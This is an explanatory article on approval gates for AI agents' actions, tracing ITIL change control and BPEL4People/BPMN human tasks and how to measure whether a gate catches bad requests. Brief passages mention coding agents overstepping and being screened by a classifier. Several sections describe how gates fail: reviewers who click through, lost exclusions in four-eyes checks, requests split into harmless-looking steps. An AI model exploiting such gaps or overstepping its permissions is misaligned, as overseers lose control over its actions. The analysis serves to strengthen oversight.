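# IT Change Approval and Business-Process Approval Applied to AI Agents

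## What an approval gate is and how to tell whether it works

An approval gate is a step at which work stops until someone with authority approves or rejects it. IT departments have long used such gates to control changes to their systems, and companies now also use them for AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions in other systems. Many of the mechanisms that make an agent wait are older than the agents, because companies built them to control the work of their own staff.

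Suppose a company's order system loses contact with its database after a server move. An agent with access to the network settings traces the fault to the firewall, the filter that controls which machines may exchange traffic, and proposes a rule that lets the order system's new address reach the database. The proposal is a tool call, an agent's request for a system to perform a single action with specified parameters. Here the parameters are a source address, a destination, a port number and the instruction to allow traffic. The company requires approval for this tool, so the firewall stays unchanged for now.

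In OpenAI's agent-building toolkit, described in *Guardrails and human review*, the run records an interruption at this point instead of executing the call. The company's application can then store the run's state and shut the run down while a request waits in a manager's queue. AWS's guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, lists what the request should contain: a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run so far. If the manager doesn't answer, sample code in Cloudflare's developer guide, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the request after 24. Cloudflare's platform can hold the request for months without keeping an agent running. When the manager answers, the same run resumes from its stored state, and the agent either adds the rule or is told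 that it may not.

IT departments would call the new firewall rule a change. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could directly or indirectly affect a service (quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*). A change request is the record that describes a proposed change and contains its approvals.

The waiting step in an approval gate draws on three traditions. ITIL's change control contributes the principle that a recognised authority must approve a change. At Boston University, for example, that authority can be a change manager or a change advisory board, a group that assesses proposed changes. Process engines, which run modelled business processes such as expense claims, contribute the user task, a step at which the engine records where the case stands and waits for a person. ServiceNow, whose software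 IT departments use to track their work, contributes the approval record, a database entry that links an approver and their answer to a particular request.

### What a gate is for

Cloudflare gives developers four reasons to put a person in the loop: regulations may require it, high-stakes operations need oversight, reviewers catch errors that an AI system might miss, and users feel more confident when they can approve critical actions. Only some of these reasons concern errors, so it helps to consider them separately.

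If the agent had written a rule that admits traffic to the database from any address, the order system would work again, but an intruder could also connect. A manager who reads the parameters can notice this and refuse the change. This is error-catching, which is what most people mean when they call an approval step a safeguard.

A gate also assigns responsibility. AWS advises companies to log each decision with the reviewer's identity, the reasons and the time, and Cloudflare's sample code writes much the same details to an audit table. If the database leaks a month later, investigators can find out who allowed the connection and why. The log serves this purpose just as well when the approver only glanced at the rule.

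Approval also covers timing. Even if the agent's rule is correct, the manager may hold it until Sunday because another team is halfway through a migration that touches the same machines. ITIL's current edition includes managing the change schedule in the purpose of its change practice, along with assessing risks and authorising changes.

Finally, a gate can satisfy a rule that the author of a change may not approve it. A European Union regulation requires financial firms' procedures for changes to software, hardware, systems or security parameters to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. Another article of the same regulation requires firms to identify the roles and steps for approving and changing firewall rules. A bank that lets an agent both request and implement firewall rules therefore needs some other function to approve them.

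A manager who approves every request within three seconds of opening it catches nothing. His name is still in the log, the requests have still passed through one queue where somebody could have spotted a clash of dates, and someone outside the requester's function has still given the approval. An auditor who checks only for the separation of roles will find it on paper. A company may have good reason to keep such a gate, but that isn't evidence that the gate stops bad changes. Conversely, a company that abolishes a gate because it catches no errors may discover that the weekly approval meeting was the only place where teams compared their schedules.

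### Four measures

Error-catching is the purpose that lends itself to counting. A request is bad, for this purpose, if the change would cause an incident or need repair once implemented. Four rates then describe the gate:

- The approval rate is the share of all requests that the gate lets through.
- The catch rate is the share of bad requests that it stops.
- The false-stop rate is the share of good requests that it stops.
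- The change fail rate is the share of implemented changes that turn out bad. Measured after the gate, it covers only what the gate approved.

Engineers who test automated gates use other terms for two of these measures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a classifier that screens the actions of the company's coding agent, reports a false-negative rate and a false-positive rate. The false-negative rate is the fraction of dangerous actions let through, or one minus the catch rate. The false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless actions blocked, which is the same as the false-stop rate.

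An invented example shows how the four measures fit together. In one year, 1,000 requests reach a gate, and 40 of them are bad. The gate stops 60 requests, of which 20 are bad and 40 are good. The catch rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. The false-stop rate is 40 out of the 960 good requests, or 4.2%. The gate approves the other 940 requests, or 94% of the total. Those 940 include the 20 bad requests it missed, so the fail rate is 2.1%, compared with 4% without the gate. The gate roughly halves the fail rate, but it stops two good changes for every bad one.

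In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-stop rate, then

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - bc - (1-b)f, \qquad \text{fail rate after the gate} = \frac{b(1-c)}{1 - bc - (1-b)f}$$

The approval rate is the easiest of the four to obtain, since any approval system can count its approvals, but the least informative. Each gate below receives the same 1,000 requests and approves 94% of them.

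| How the gate picks the 60 it stops | Bad stopped | Good stopped | Catch rate | False-stop rate | Fail rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 20 | 40 | 50% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Finds every bad request | 40 | 20 | 100% | 2.1% | 0% |
| By lot (on average) | 2.4 | 57.6 | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Stops only good requests | 0 | 60 | 0% | 6.3% | 4.3% |

A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are approving requests without checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. That may well be true, but a flawless reviewer would also approve more than 97% if fewer than 3% of the commands were dangerous.

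Anthropic describes a test alongside that figure that provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. This is a true catch rate, because the experimenters knew which request was bad. However, Anthropic published the result to argue for replacing these prompts with its own automated check. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at stake, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. People who approve changes to a company's live systems, a few at a time and under their own names, might do better. The 97% and the 13.6% describe different groups of people, so they should not be combined in a single calculation.

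These rates can also change without any reviewer becoming more or less careful. First, they depend on which requests reach the gate. AWS recommends that low-risk, reversible agent actions run without review, that medium-risk actions proceed while an operator stays informed, and that only high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. A company that adopts this scheme removes many harmless requests from the queue, so its approval rate will probably fall. Second, the rates depend on how the gate handles unanswered requests. Cloudflare suggests escalating or rejecting a request that nobody answers in reasonable time, and OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to treat a review that times out as a refusal. Requests rejected this way look like stops in the log, though no one has judged them.

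The rates also weight all bad changes equally. A gate that stops 20 misspelt labels and misses 20 database deletions scores the same 50% as one that does the opposite. None of the rates measures the hours that the 940 approved changes spent waiting.

### Why companies seldom know their catch rate

A real company would not know, as the invented example assumed, that 20 of the 60 stopped requests were bad and 40 were good. It would see 1,000 requests, 60 refusals and, if it keeps good incident records, 20 failures among the 940 changes that went ahead. Because the refused changes never ran, the company can't tell from these records how many would have caused trouble. The catch rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of them would have, to 75%, if all 60 would have and the gate therefore stopped 60 of 80 bad requests.

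Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released him. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering the problem while advising a small-loans company that wanted to know whether a model could make better decisions than its loan officers. The company could check whether borrowers had repaid loans that the officers had approved and the model would have refused, but it had no repayment data for applicants whom the officers had refused and the model would have approved, because they never received loans. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that diagnostic medicine has the same problem, called verification bias, in which the estimate of a test's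 accuracy is distorted if only selected patients go on to the definitive examination.

Checking whether a refusal was right is somewhat easier in IT than in lending, because engineers can try the refused change on a copy of the system. But the copy has to resemble the live system closely enough for the fault to appear, and someone has to spend time on a change the company has already rejected. Collecting real bad requests is also slow. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions but only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, because each case required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it.

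One way around the problem is to plant bad requests, as in the study with paid testers. Another is to compare two gates, using a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that D'Amour explains and that applies well to change approval. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 requests to each of two review procedures. The stricter one refuses 60 requests and approves 20 changes that fail; the looser one refuses 30 and approves 32 that fail. Random assignment gives both about the same number of bad requests, so the stricter procedure must have stopped about 12 more of them. It refused 30 more requests in all, so about 18 of the extra refusals blocked good changes. The company still doesn't know what share of bad requests either procedure catches, but it can estimate how many more bad and good changes the stricter one blocks. The method assumes that the outcome of one case doesn't depend on decisions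 about others. That is often doubtful for software, where two changes can each be harmless alone and break a service together.

Even a complete record of refusals leaves out the requests that people never made. The best measurements of these missing requests come from health care. *Screening Through Soft Spending Limits* (Gandhi and Shi, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, studies a rule introduced in 2006 by Medicare, the American public insurer for older people. Once a patient's physical therapy had cost $1,740 in a year, the therapist had to document medical need to keep billing, and Medicare could approve or deny the claim. The rule cut spending by 8%. Denials accounted for 58% of the saving, and the other 42% came from patients and therapists who stopped short of the limit and so never sought approval.

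Medicare's denials fell more heavily on patients with less apparent need, so the reviewers were telling cases apart, but deterrence cut needed and unneeded care alike. Gandhi and Shi also found that, at equal need, patients of small practices were 55% more likely to meet a denial than patients of large ones, chiefly because large practices were better at supplying the paperwork. A refusal may therefore depend more on the paperwork than on the merits of the case. None of these proportions transfers to IT, where the stakes and the effort of asking are different, but a change log also omits requests that were never made, such as a security update that an engineer put off because the request form was long.

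The hospital study *Promoting improved utilization of laboratory testing* shows how approval figures can miss abandoned requests. From July 2012, the hospital required a specialist's approval for 170 tests that it sent to outside laboratories. Orders for these tests fell by 23%, and reviewers rejected 60% of the requests they received. The analysis could not include doctors who began an order, saw the warning and gave up, so the number of sensible tests lost along with the wasteful ones is unknown.

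A gate can also improve requests before they arrive. An engineer who expects questions may test a change twice and write down how to undo it, and a change that would have failed may then succeed. The catch rate and false-stop rate don't measure this improvement because the request is already good when it reaches the approver. A gate can also make requests worse if engineers take less care because they trust someone else to check. To measure either effect, a company would have to compare failures between similar teams with and without a gate, and count the changes each group never attempted.

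## Change advisory boards and ITIL, from the 1980s to 2019

Engineers used boards to control changes before IT departments did. On a large aerospace or defence project, the teams agree on a baseline, which is a full description of the product at a given stage. A configuration control board then decides on each proposed change to the baseline. Without such a board, one team might move a bracket and leave no room for a cable that another team had designed.

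A running computer service has the same problem, since many teams depend on parts that others maintain. *Brief History of ITIL* (2007) reports that in 1986 the Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency, a British government body, authorised a programme to develop common guidance on operating government IT more efficiently. The government had not been getting the benefits it expected from its applications, and ManageEngine's *ITIL evolution* describes the remedy as a set of good practices for running them. A team of about a dozen people under John Stewart set out to document what successful organisations already did. The first books appeared in 1989, and one of them, about 50 to 70 pages long, covered change management.

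ITIL's methods and vocabulary show its debt to the engineering boards more clearly than any documented history does. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Identity management timeline* (2007) identifies a more immediate source, saying that a four-volume IBM series from the 1980s on managing information systems was a key input to the first ITIL books. But Microsoft's *Change and Configuration SMF Overview*, a later guide for IT departments, still uses the engineering term "baseline" when it defines a change as an alteration to "approved, supported, or baselined" components.

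The same guide describes a change advisory board as a group of people from different functions who weigh each request's business need, priority, cost and benefit, and possible effects on other systems or processes. If separate teams run the database, the network and the order system, no one person can judge all of this. Business need and priority also have little to do with whether the change will work, so a board may be useful even if it never finds a technical error.

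### A normal change, step by step

ITIL divides changes into three classes. Standard changes are approved in advance, normal changes are assessed case by case, and emergency changes follow a faster route. Cisco's *Change Management* breaks a normal change into 14 steps, from planning to closure. For example, the process might begin when an engineer wants to upgrade the database behind her company's order system because the supplier will soon stop issuing security fixes for the old version.

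In Cisco's sequence, she plans and tests the upgrade before she files a request. The test, on a copy of the database, takes 90 minutes. Her manager approves a short proposal, agreeing that the upgrade is worth doing, and she then writes the change request. It states what will change and why, which systems the upgrade affects, who will do the work, how the test went and when she would like to start. It also includes a back-out plan for restoring the old version if the upgrade fails. A colleague reads the upgrade script and approves the technical side of the change.

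The change manager, who runs the process, checks that the request is complete and classifies it. No pre-approved procedure covers the upgrade and no incident makes it urgent, so it is a normal change. He also rates its size. Microsoft's guide bases this rating on the change's effect on IT and the business, its complexity, and the people, money and time it needs.

To assess the impact, he looks up which other systems use the database. Many companies keep this information in a configuration management database, a record of their IT components and the connections between them. The record lists the order system and the warehouse system, but not the spreadsheet that the finance department fills from the database at the end of each month, because nobody registered it.

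At the weekly board meeting, the finance representative points out that the upgrade would fall on month-end weekend. A storage engineer notices that restoring the old version would take three hours, because the upgrade converts the data files. The proposed window is 2:00 to 6:00 on Sunday morning. If the upgrade ran until 3:30 and then failed, the old version would not be back until 6:30, after the warehouse opens.

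The board therefore recommends starting at 1:00 the following Sunday. The upgrade should finish by 2:30, which leaves half an hour for checks. If the order system isn't working at 3:00, the engineer must start restoring the old version, which will be running again by 6:00. The change manager authorises the upgrade on these terms and enters it in the change schedule, a shared calendar of planned changes. The network team sees the entry and moves its own work to another night.

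On the Sunday, the engineer carries out the upgrade and records the result. A few days later, the team compares the outcome with the plan in a post-implementation review. One report now runs slowly. The test missed this because the copy held only a year of orders. The team notes this for next time, and the change manager closes the request.

The manager, the colleague and the change manager could each have stopped this upgrade. The board saw a description of the work but not the script. The description was enough to reveal the clash with month-end and the short window, but the board would not have seen a wrong setting deep in the script, so catching one depended on the colleague.

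### Approval in advance and approval in a hurry

Metro State University's *Change Enablement* describes a standard change as a low-risk, routine change that follows a well-established and documented procedure. Renewing a website's security certificate might qualify. Someone with authority assesses the procedure once, and staff can then reuse it without a new assessment. The approval covers only that procedure, so an engineer who departs from it partway through is making an unapproved change.

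A change is classed as an emergency because of its urgency rather than its risk. BMC, a maker of IT management software, gives resolving an incident and installing a security patch as examples. A smaller group than usual, chosen because it can answer quickly, may authorise the change, and speed takes priority over scheduling and documentation. ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* adds that such changes typically require a review after implementation.

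| Class | What puts a change in this class | When assessment happens | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Low risk, routine, documented procedure | Once, for the procedure | Whoever approved the procedure |
| Normal | Fits neither of the other classes | Each time, in proportion to the risk | The person or group responsible for that type of change |
| Emergency | Cannot wait for the usual process | Quickly beforehand, with a review afterwards | Often a smaller group that can answer fast |

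Anyone who wants to avoid the board may be tempted to class a change as an emergency. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, found that some financial firms classed almost 20% of their changes in 2019 as emergencies, compared with 3% to 5% across its sample. The FCA also saw a link between emergency changes and ageing technology, so a high share may mean that a firm's systems keep breaking rather than that its engineers are avoiding review.

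### The case for control

In the mid-2000s the IT Process Institute, a small research firm in Eugene, Oregon, studied whether companies with stricter controls ran their IT better. The question mattered to American companies because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate accounting law, had required them to add controls over systems that affect their financial figures. Baseline, a business-technology magazine, reported that many resented the work.

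The IT Process Institute's *IT Controls Performance Study* summarises the first study, which used survey responses from 98 organisations. With help from researchers at three American universities, the institute compared the organisations' use of 63 controls with 25 performance measures. The controls came from COBIT, a framework for governing and auditing IT. The institute identified 21 "foundational" controls with the biggest effect. Organisations that used them had 12% to 37% less unplanned work, a 12% to 26% higher rate of successful changes, and 2.5 to 5.4 times as many servers per administrator.

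These differences are large partly because the other organisations were doing badly. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so an improvement of 26% is possible only if the comparison group's rate was below 80%. A company whose changes nearly always succeed has much less to gain.

A survey of this kind also can't show that the controls caused the better results. A company with thousands of identical servers, for example, needs few administrators per server and can also keep its records in order more easily. With 63 controls and 25 measures, there are also 1,575 possible pairs, and about 79 of them would look significant by chance at the customary 5% threshold, even if no control had any effect.

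A second study, by the IT Process Institute (2007), examined change management more closely, covering 341 organisations, 57 practices and 15 performance measures. Of 12 sets of common practices, seven predicted top performance and five had no statistically significant effect. Tracking and overseeing changes were "necessary, but not sufficient on their own". Rigorous building, testing and rollback of releases had a broad effect on performance. The institute concluded that companies should begin with change management but make release management their goal. In its *Change Configuration and Release Performance Benchmark*, it added that many commonly recommended ITIL practices don't predict top performance.

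The evidence for detecting unauthorised changes is more favourable. Enterprise Systems Journal's *A Checklist for Process Improvement Metrics that Matter* (2007) reports a survey, in line with the institute's research, in which two controls set high performers apart: active monitoring of systems for unauthorised changes, and defined consequences for people who made them on purpose. In the institute's 2007 study, too, the main predictors of a stable and secure environment were practices built around standard configurations, accurate information about the approved and current state, and detection of configuration changes. Restricted access to live systems and clear separation of duties also predicted better performance.

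To detect unapproved changes, software records the approved state of a server, checks the actual state at intervals and lists the differences. Staff then try to match each difference to a change request. If they find no request, someone has either made a change without approval or forgotten to file the paperwork.

An approval gate needs this kind of check because it has no effect on changes that bypass it. In the invented example from the opening section, a gate that caught half of the bad requests reduced the change fail rate from 4% to 2.1%. If engineers made another 500 changes without requesting approval, and 4% of those failed, the overall fail rate would rise to 2.8%, although the gate would still catch half of the bad requests it received.

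The institute's findings therefore support a system of control more than they support the board's judgement. Neither study compared the same changes with and without a board's approval. The sponsors of the 2007 study included Tripwire, whose best-known product detects changes to files. Tripwire's chief technology officer, Gene Kim, had contributed to the early development of the first study. The findings on detection suited his company, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. Two other sponsors, CA and BMC, sold software for managing IT services and had less to gain from a finding that many ITIL practices made no measurable difference.

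Auditors still make a broader case for change management. IIA's *IT Change Management, 4th Edition* (2026), a guide for internal auditors, lists its benefits when done effectively as addressing risk, reducing unplanned work, limiting unintended results and improving service quality. The institute's first study gives some support to the claim about unplanned work, but the correlation it found was with a whole group of controls.

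### Change authority and ITIL 4

By 2019, surveys of software teams had begun to cast doubt on the idea that approval from outside a team improves its results. ITIL 4, which appeared that year, also moved away from the change advisory board. Earlier editions had called the procedure change management. ITIL 4's detailed guide, published in 2020, calls it change enablement and states that the purpose of the practice is to maximise the number of successful changes. AWS describes the goal to its cloud customers as greater speed with the same or better control of risk, which requires automating part of the path from code to live service.

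The new arrangement centres on the change authority, the person or group that authorises a change. BMC's examples include a team, a supervisor, a chief executive, a customer and a regulator, depending on the change and the organisation. Running the procedure is a separate role. O'Reilly's *Value Streams for New Services* lists the change manager and the change coordinator separately from the change authority.

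A company decides in advance which authority may approve which type of change. For the database upgrade, a colleague's review might be enough if the team could restore the old version within minutes. When restoration takes three hours and the finance department depends on the data, it still makes sense to involve a wider group. Metro State University lists peer review and automated testing as ways to decentralise authorisation, and keeps the board as an expert adviser on high-impact changes. EasyVista's *The Change Enablement Practice* says the board is now hard to find in the ITIL 4 guidance.

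Automated testing departs furthest from the usual idea of authority, because nobody approves a particular change if it goes live as soon as it passes its tests. People decided earlier, when they wrote the tests and chose which changes could rely on them. This resembles a standard change, except that the tests examine each result instead of relying on a familiar procedure.

### Version 5 and AI

PeopleCert, which owns ITIL, announced Version 5 in January 2026. The new edition keeps change enablement and defines it almost as before. The glossary definition, reproduced in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*, does not mention AI agents. For now, the detailed procedure is still ITIL 4's. In EasyVista's *Inside ITIL 5* (2026), published in June, PeopleCert's senior ITIL architect Roman Jouravlev wrote that updated guides to all 34 practices should be available by the end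 of the year and would cover established uses of AI in each.

PeopleCert has dealt with AI mainly as a matter of corporate governance. Its *ITIL AI Governance* (2025) argues that a system that processes thousands of loan applications an hour cannot wait for a person to approve each decision. It calls for a shift "from approval-based governance to guardrails-based governance", in which people set boundaries and the system acts freely within them. It also says companies should define when a person must intervene, such as when risk is high, confidence is low, a decision is ethically sensitive or a regulation requires it.

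People set a guardrail in advance, as they do the steps of a standard change, but a guardrail sets only limits and the system chooses the steps within them. The white paper's examples are loan decisions and traffic control, where the system makes many decisions of a known kind. An agent with access to a company's network, however, may take actions that the people who set its limits never considered.

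PeopleCert's later material still deals with general principles. Finister, in *ITIL AI Governance (Version 5)*, describes the new governance module as a management guide, not a technical manual, and wants humans "in the loop". PeopleCert's *ITIL AI Governance (Version 5)* recommends human oversight and an "off" button for uses of AI with a wide impact. Alstrom (2026), in *ITIL 5, AI, and the New Shape of Change Enablement*, comes closest to daily practice. He imagines a small IT team using an AI assistant to review the risks of an update, generate a rollback checklist and draft the message to users. People still make the change in his example, so it doesn't cover who should approve a change made by an agent.

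### What an agent's action can take over from ITIL

Much of a change request fits the agent in the opening example, which proposed a firewall rule so that an order system could reach its database. The company could treat "open one port between two named internal machines" as a standard change and let the agent add such rules without asking. Software would have to check each rule's parameters, so that a rule admitting traffic from any address would still need approval. Pre-approving "restore the connection" would be much riskier, because the agent would choose its own steps, and a standard change is safe to approve in advance only because its steps are known.

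The company can also rate the risk of the rule from the machines it affects and the traffic it admits, without relying on the agent's description. The back-out plan is to delete the rule, although that won't retrieve data an intruder has already copied. If software can read the change schedule, the gate can hold the rule until a migration on the same machines has finished. Detecting unauthorised changes needs the least adaptation, because comparing a firewall with its approved state works the same way whoever altered it.

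However, the procedure works only if there are few enough changes for people to consider, and that was already in doubt before agents arrived. In 2019, the financial firms in the FCA's sample made an average of 35,000 changes each. If a firm had sent all of its changes to a weekly board, each meeting would have covered about 670 requests and, at five minutes per request, lasted 56 hours. Pre-approval and delegation make such volumes manageable for people, but an agent that works around the clock can quickly add to them.

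An agent's work also doesn't divide naturally into changes. The database upgrade was a single request, though the script behind it may have contained dozens of commands. A gate that stops every tool call turns one piece of work into dozens of requests. The approver then sees each step separately, and a new firewall rule and a new user account may each look harmless even though together they let an outsider in. Approving the agent's whole plan would be closer to ITIL's procedure. But an agent chooses its later steps based on earlier results, so what it does may differ from the plan the approver read.

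ITIL's procedure also assumes that a person wrote the change. The board can ask the engineer what she tested and whether she will be available when the change is made, and she has a reputation to protect. An agent can answer the same questions fluently, but the approver would do better to check results taken directly from the test system. Defined consequences for unauthorised changes, one of the two controls that distinguished high performers in 2007, require someone to hold accountable. With an agent, that has to be the person who gave it the access or the task.

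Finally, the procedure depends on days of notice. The finance representative could object to the upgrade because she heard about it at a meeting before it happened. An agent repairing a broken connection needs an answer within minutes, so most of its requests would qualify as emergencies. Under ITIL's emergency route, a change gets a less thorough assessment beforehand and typically a review afterwards, which is workable when emergencies are 3% to 5% of changes. If agents' routine work were handled this way, people would review most of it only after it had taken effect.

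## Human tasks in business-process engines, from 2005

ITIL sets out who should approve a change, but a company can follow it with paper forms and a weekly meeting. A process engine enforces the wait for approval by holding the next step until a person has answered. Older engines, called workflow systems, had long passed work from one person to another, but the process language that many software companies adopted in the early 2000s had no step for a person to carry out.

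That language was WS-BPEL, or BPEL. A BPEL process calls web services, which are programs that other programs can use over a network, and passes data from one to the next. A process for booking a trip might call an airline's service and then a hotel's, and cancel the flight if the hotel had no room. A committee at OASIS, a standards consortium, developed BPEL. The committee's charter, whose scope was reproduced on Cover Pages, a website about such standards, limited the work to the order of activities, the matching of messages to cases, recovery from failures, and relations between pairs of services, and left everything else for a later charter.

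BPEL calls a service through a step named "invoke". A programmer could in principle put a person behind a service and invoke that, but Trickovic (2005), a standards architect at the software company SAP, argued in *BPEL4People* that this would cause many problems. Trickovic pointed out that with people the engine has to create a work item, offer it to everyone who is eligible, let one of them claim it, and offer it again if that person gives it up. "Invoke" cannot express any of this. TU Wien noted that companies that needed people in a BPEL process had to build their own solutions.

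Trickovic also described a process that needs several inputs within a few hours and doesn't receive them all. Plain BPEL could raise an error and undo earlier steps, even if the case had been running for days. A person could instead decide to go ahead with the inputs already received, allow more time or supply the missing inputs.

IBM and SAP proposed an extension to BPEL called BPEL4People in July 2005. They worked outside the OASIS committee because, Trickovic wrote, widening its charter would have delayed BPEL. According to a later update to Cover Pages (2005), six companies published two detailed specifications in June 2007. An OASIS committee approved revised versions in August 2010. OASIS lists one of them, WS-HumanTask, as a committee specification, a step below a full OASIS standard.

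OASIS's *WS-BPEL Extension for People (BPEL4People) Specification Version 1.1* (2010) adds a step to BPEL, the people activity, which completes only when a person's answer arrives. OASIS's *Web Services* (2010), the specification of WS-HumanTask, defines the task that the person receives. It puts tasks in separate software so that any application can create one. In older workflow systems, only the system's own processes could create tasks. The separation also suits AI agents, because the program that needs an approval doesn't have to find the approver or collect the answer.

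In January 2011, another consortium, the Object Management Group, released BPMN 2.0, which made the user task part of a widely used notation. BPMN began as a way to draw processes, with boxes for activities and diamonds, called gateways, where the path divides. Version 2.0 added a file format and rules for execution, so an engine could run the diagram. It also includes the ad-hoc sub-process, a group of activities with no fixed order. Some agent platforms now use this sub-process to let a language model choose the next step.

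A user task appears in a BPMN diagram as a box with a small figure of a person in the corner, and a modeller can specify WS-HumanTask as the technology behind it. A similar box with a hand in the corner represents a manual task, which someone does without the engine's help, such as phoning a customer. An engine doesn't wait at a manual task, so if a modeller draws an approval as one by mistake, the process continues without an answer, even though the diagram looks much the same to a manager.

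### From work item to decision

OASIS illustrates the human task with a mortgage application that needs manual approval because its value exceeds a set limit. Suppose the limit is €300,000 and an applicant asks for €400,000. The engine collects the applicant's details and runs the automatic checks. At a gateway, it compares the amount with the limit and follows the path to the user task. It then saves the state of the case, including the current step, the data so far and an identifier for matching the eventual answer to this application.

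Next, the engine creates a task containing the application data. It queries the bank's staff directory for people who may handle the task, such as loan officers in the applicant's region, and removes anyone the model excludes. If the query fails or returns nobody, the task stays in its initial state, Created, until an administrator nominates someone.

If several officers are eligible, the task enters the Ready state and appears on all their task lists. When one of them, Maria, claims it, it becomes Reserved and her colleagues can no longer claim it. When she starts work, it becomes InProgress. If she can't finish, she can delegate the task to a colleague or release it, which returns it to Ready with her comments and attachments intact. If nobody acts in time, timers in the model can send a reminder, reassign the task or cancel it.

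Maria rejects the application. Her software sends a "complete" operation with her answer. The task software accepts the operation if the task is in progress, she has the right role and she has supplied any required answer. The engine then stores her answer as part of the case and moves to the next gateway. Each path out of that gateway has a condition, so her rejection leads to a letter to the applicant, while an approval would have led to a loan contract.

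Without that second gateway, Maria's answer would have no effect. A modeller can easily leave it out, as a sample process in OASIS's own specification does. Staff vote for an employee of the month, and two people must approve the result. According to the accompanying description, the process ends if either of them rejects it. The printed code contains both approval steps but no branch after them, and the second answer overwrites the first. An engine running this code would announce the winner even if both approvers had said no. The sample exists only to illustrate features, and a bank would probably find such a mistake in testing, but it would have to test a rejection, because the process works correctly when everyone approves.

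### How a process can wait for weeks

An ordinary program that waits for an answer stays in the computer's memory, along with its data. If the machine restarts, both are lost. This is tolerable when another program will reply within seconds, but not when the answer must come from a loan officer who is on holiday.

A process engine saves the case before it waits. Camunda 7, a widely used BPMN engine, writes the case to a database when it reaches a user task, then frees the processing thread. Until Maria answers, the application exists only as rows in the database. Ten thousand waiting applications use storage but almost no processing time, and the bank can restart or replace the server while they wait.

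Maria's answer resumes the case. When a BPEL process hands a task to separate software, OASIS requires the process to send a return address and data identifying the case, so the answer reaches the right case. The engine loads the saved rows and continues from the user task. It doesn't repeat the earlier steps, so the bank doesn't pay for a second credit check. OpenAI's toolkit and Cloudflare's platform store and resume an agent's run in much the same way.

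The saved data can go out of date, however. The applicant may have lost her job during the three weeks her file waited, and the engine will still use the old salary unless the model includes a fresh check. Similarly, by the time the manager approves the agent's firewall rule for the order system, a network engineer may have given that system's address to another machine, and the rule would then let the wrong machine reach the database. Software that runs a tool call after a long wait should therefore first recheck the facts behind the request.

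### The four-eyes rule

The four-eyes rule requires two different people to take part in a decision. Some regulations require it, as Trickovic told the software news site InfoQ when explaining why business processes need people. To enforce the rule, an engine needs a record of who did what earlier in the same case. *BPEL4People Revisited* explains that a process with tasks defined inside it has this information and can assign the next task to the same person or to someone else.

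In the employee-of-the-month process, both approvals go to the same group of approvers. The second approval also has a list of excluded owners, people who may not take the task. The process fills this list by looking up who owned the first approval. If Ana owned it, the engine removes her from the candidates for the second approval and refuses any attempt she makes to act on it. A modeller can exclude the person who started the process in the same way, which prevents people from approving their own requests. BPMN 2.0 has no equivalent list, so a modeller has to write the exclusion into the expression that specifies who may take the task, or use a feature of the particular engine.

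The rule can fail even when the model includes it. OASIS's lookup function returns an empty user if an error occurs, because the expression language has no way to report one. The engine could then fail to exclude Ana, letting her approve twice. OASIS also lets software suppliers decide whether an administrator may complete someone else's task. Completing a task doesn't change its recorded owner, so an administrator who completed Ana's approval for her could also give the second approval if he belonged to the group of approvers.

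The engine compares user accounts, so someone with two accounts, or with a colleague's password, can act as both approvers. If an agent files requests under its own account, excluding the requester doesn't exclude the engineer who gave the agent its task, and she can approve work she ordered herself. To prevent this, the company has to record her as the requester.

No engine can check whether an approver understood the case. Maria's rejection would have counted even if she had never opened the file. The OASIS specification allows people to complete many tasks in a single batch operation, so a task list can offer a button that approves everything on it. The task history records when someone claimed, started and completed each task, so an auditor can find approvals that took two seconds. But an approver who opens a file and leaves it for an hour will appear to have spent that hour studying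 it.

### What a second person adds

Suppose that each of two reviewers catches a share *c* of bad requests, that they judge independently, and that either can stop a request. Together they catch

$$1-(1-c)^2$$

Two reviewers who each catch 50% of bad requests would together catch 75%. The same formula applies to false stops. In the invented example from the opening section, a second, equally good reviewer would raise the number of bad requests caught from 20 to 30, but also the number of good requests stopped from 40 to about 78.

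A second approver adds less if both approvers tend to miss the same things. Neither will catch a fault that doesn't appear in the request. The second may also rely on the first, in the extreme case so much that she adds nothing. BPEL4People lets a process pass comments from earlier tasks to later ones. A note such as "checked with finance" can save the second approver time, but she may then decide not to check for herself. A modeller who wants independent judgements can withhold the first approver's comments from the second.

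The most relevant controlled evidence comes from nursing, where hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulated case and randomly assigned nurses to a single or a double check. Nurses checking alone noticed an incorrect dose 9% of the time, compared with 33% for pairs. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. These are true catch rates, but the trial was small, and the difference for the dose could be due to chance.

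Double checks in daily practice look less effective. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of them. Only 36 of these, or 1%, received an independent check. For another 3,296, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Among the doses that required a double check, those that received one did not have significantly fewer errors than those where the check was missing or incomplete.

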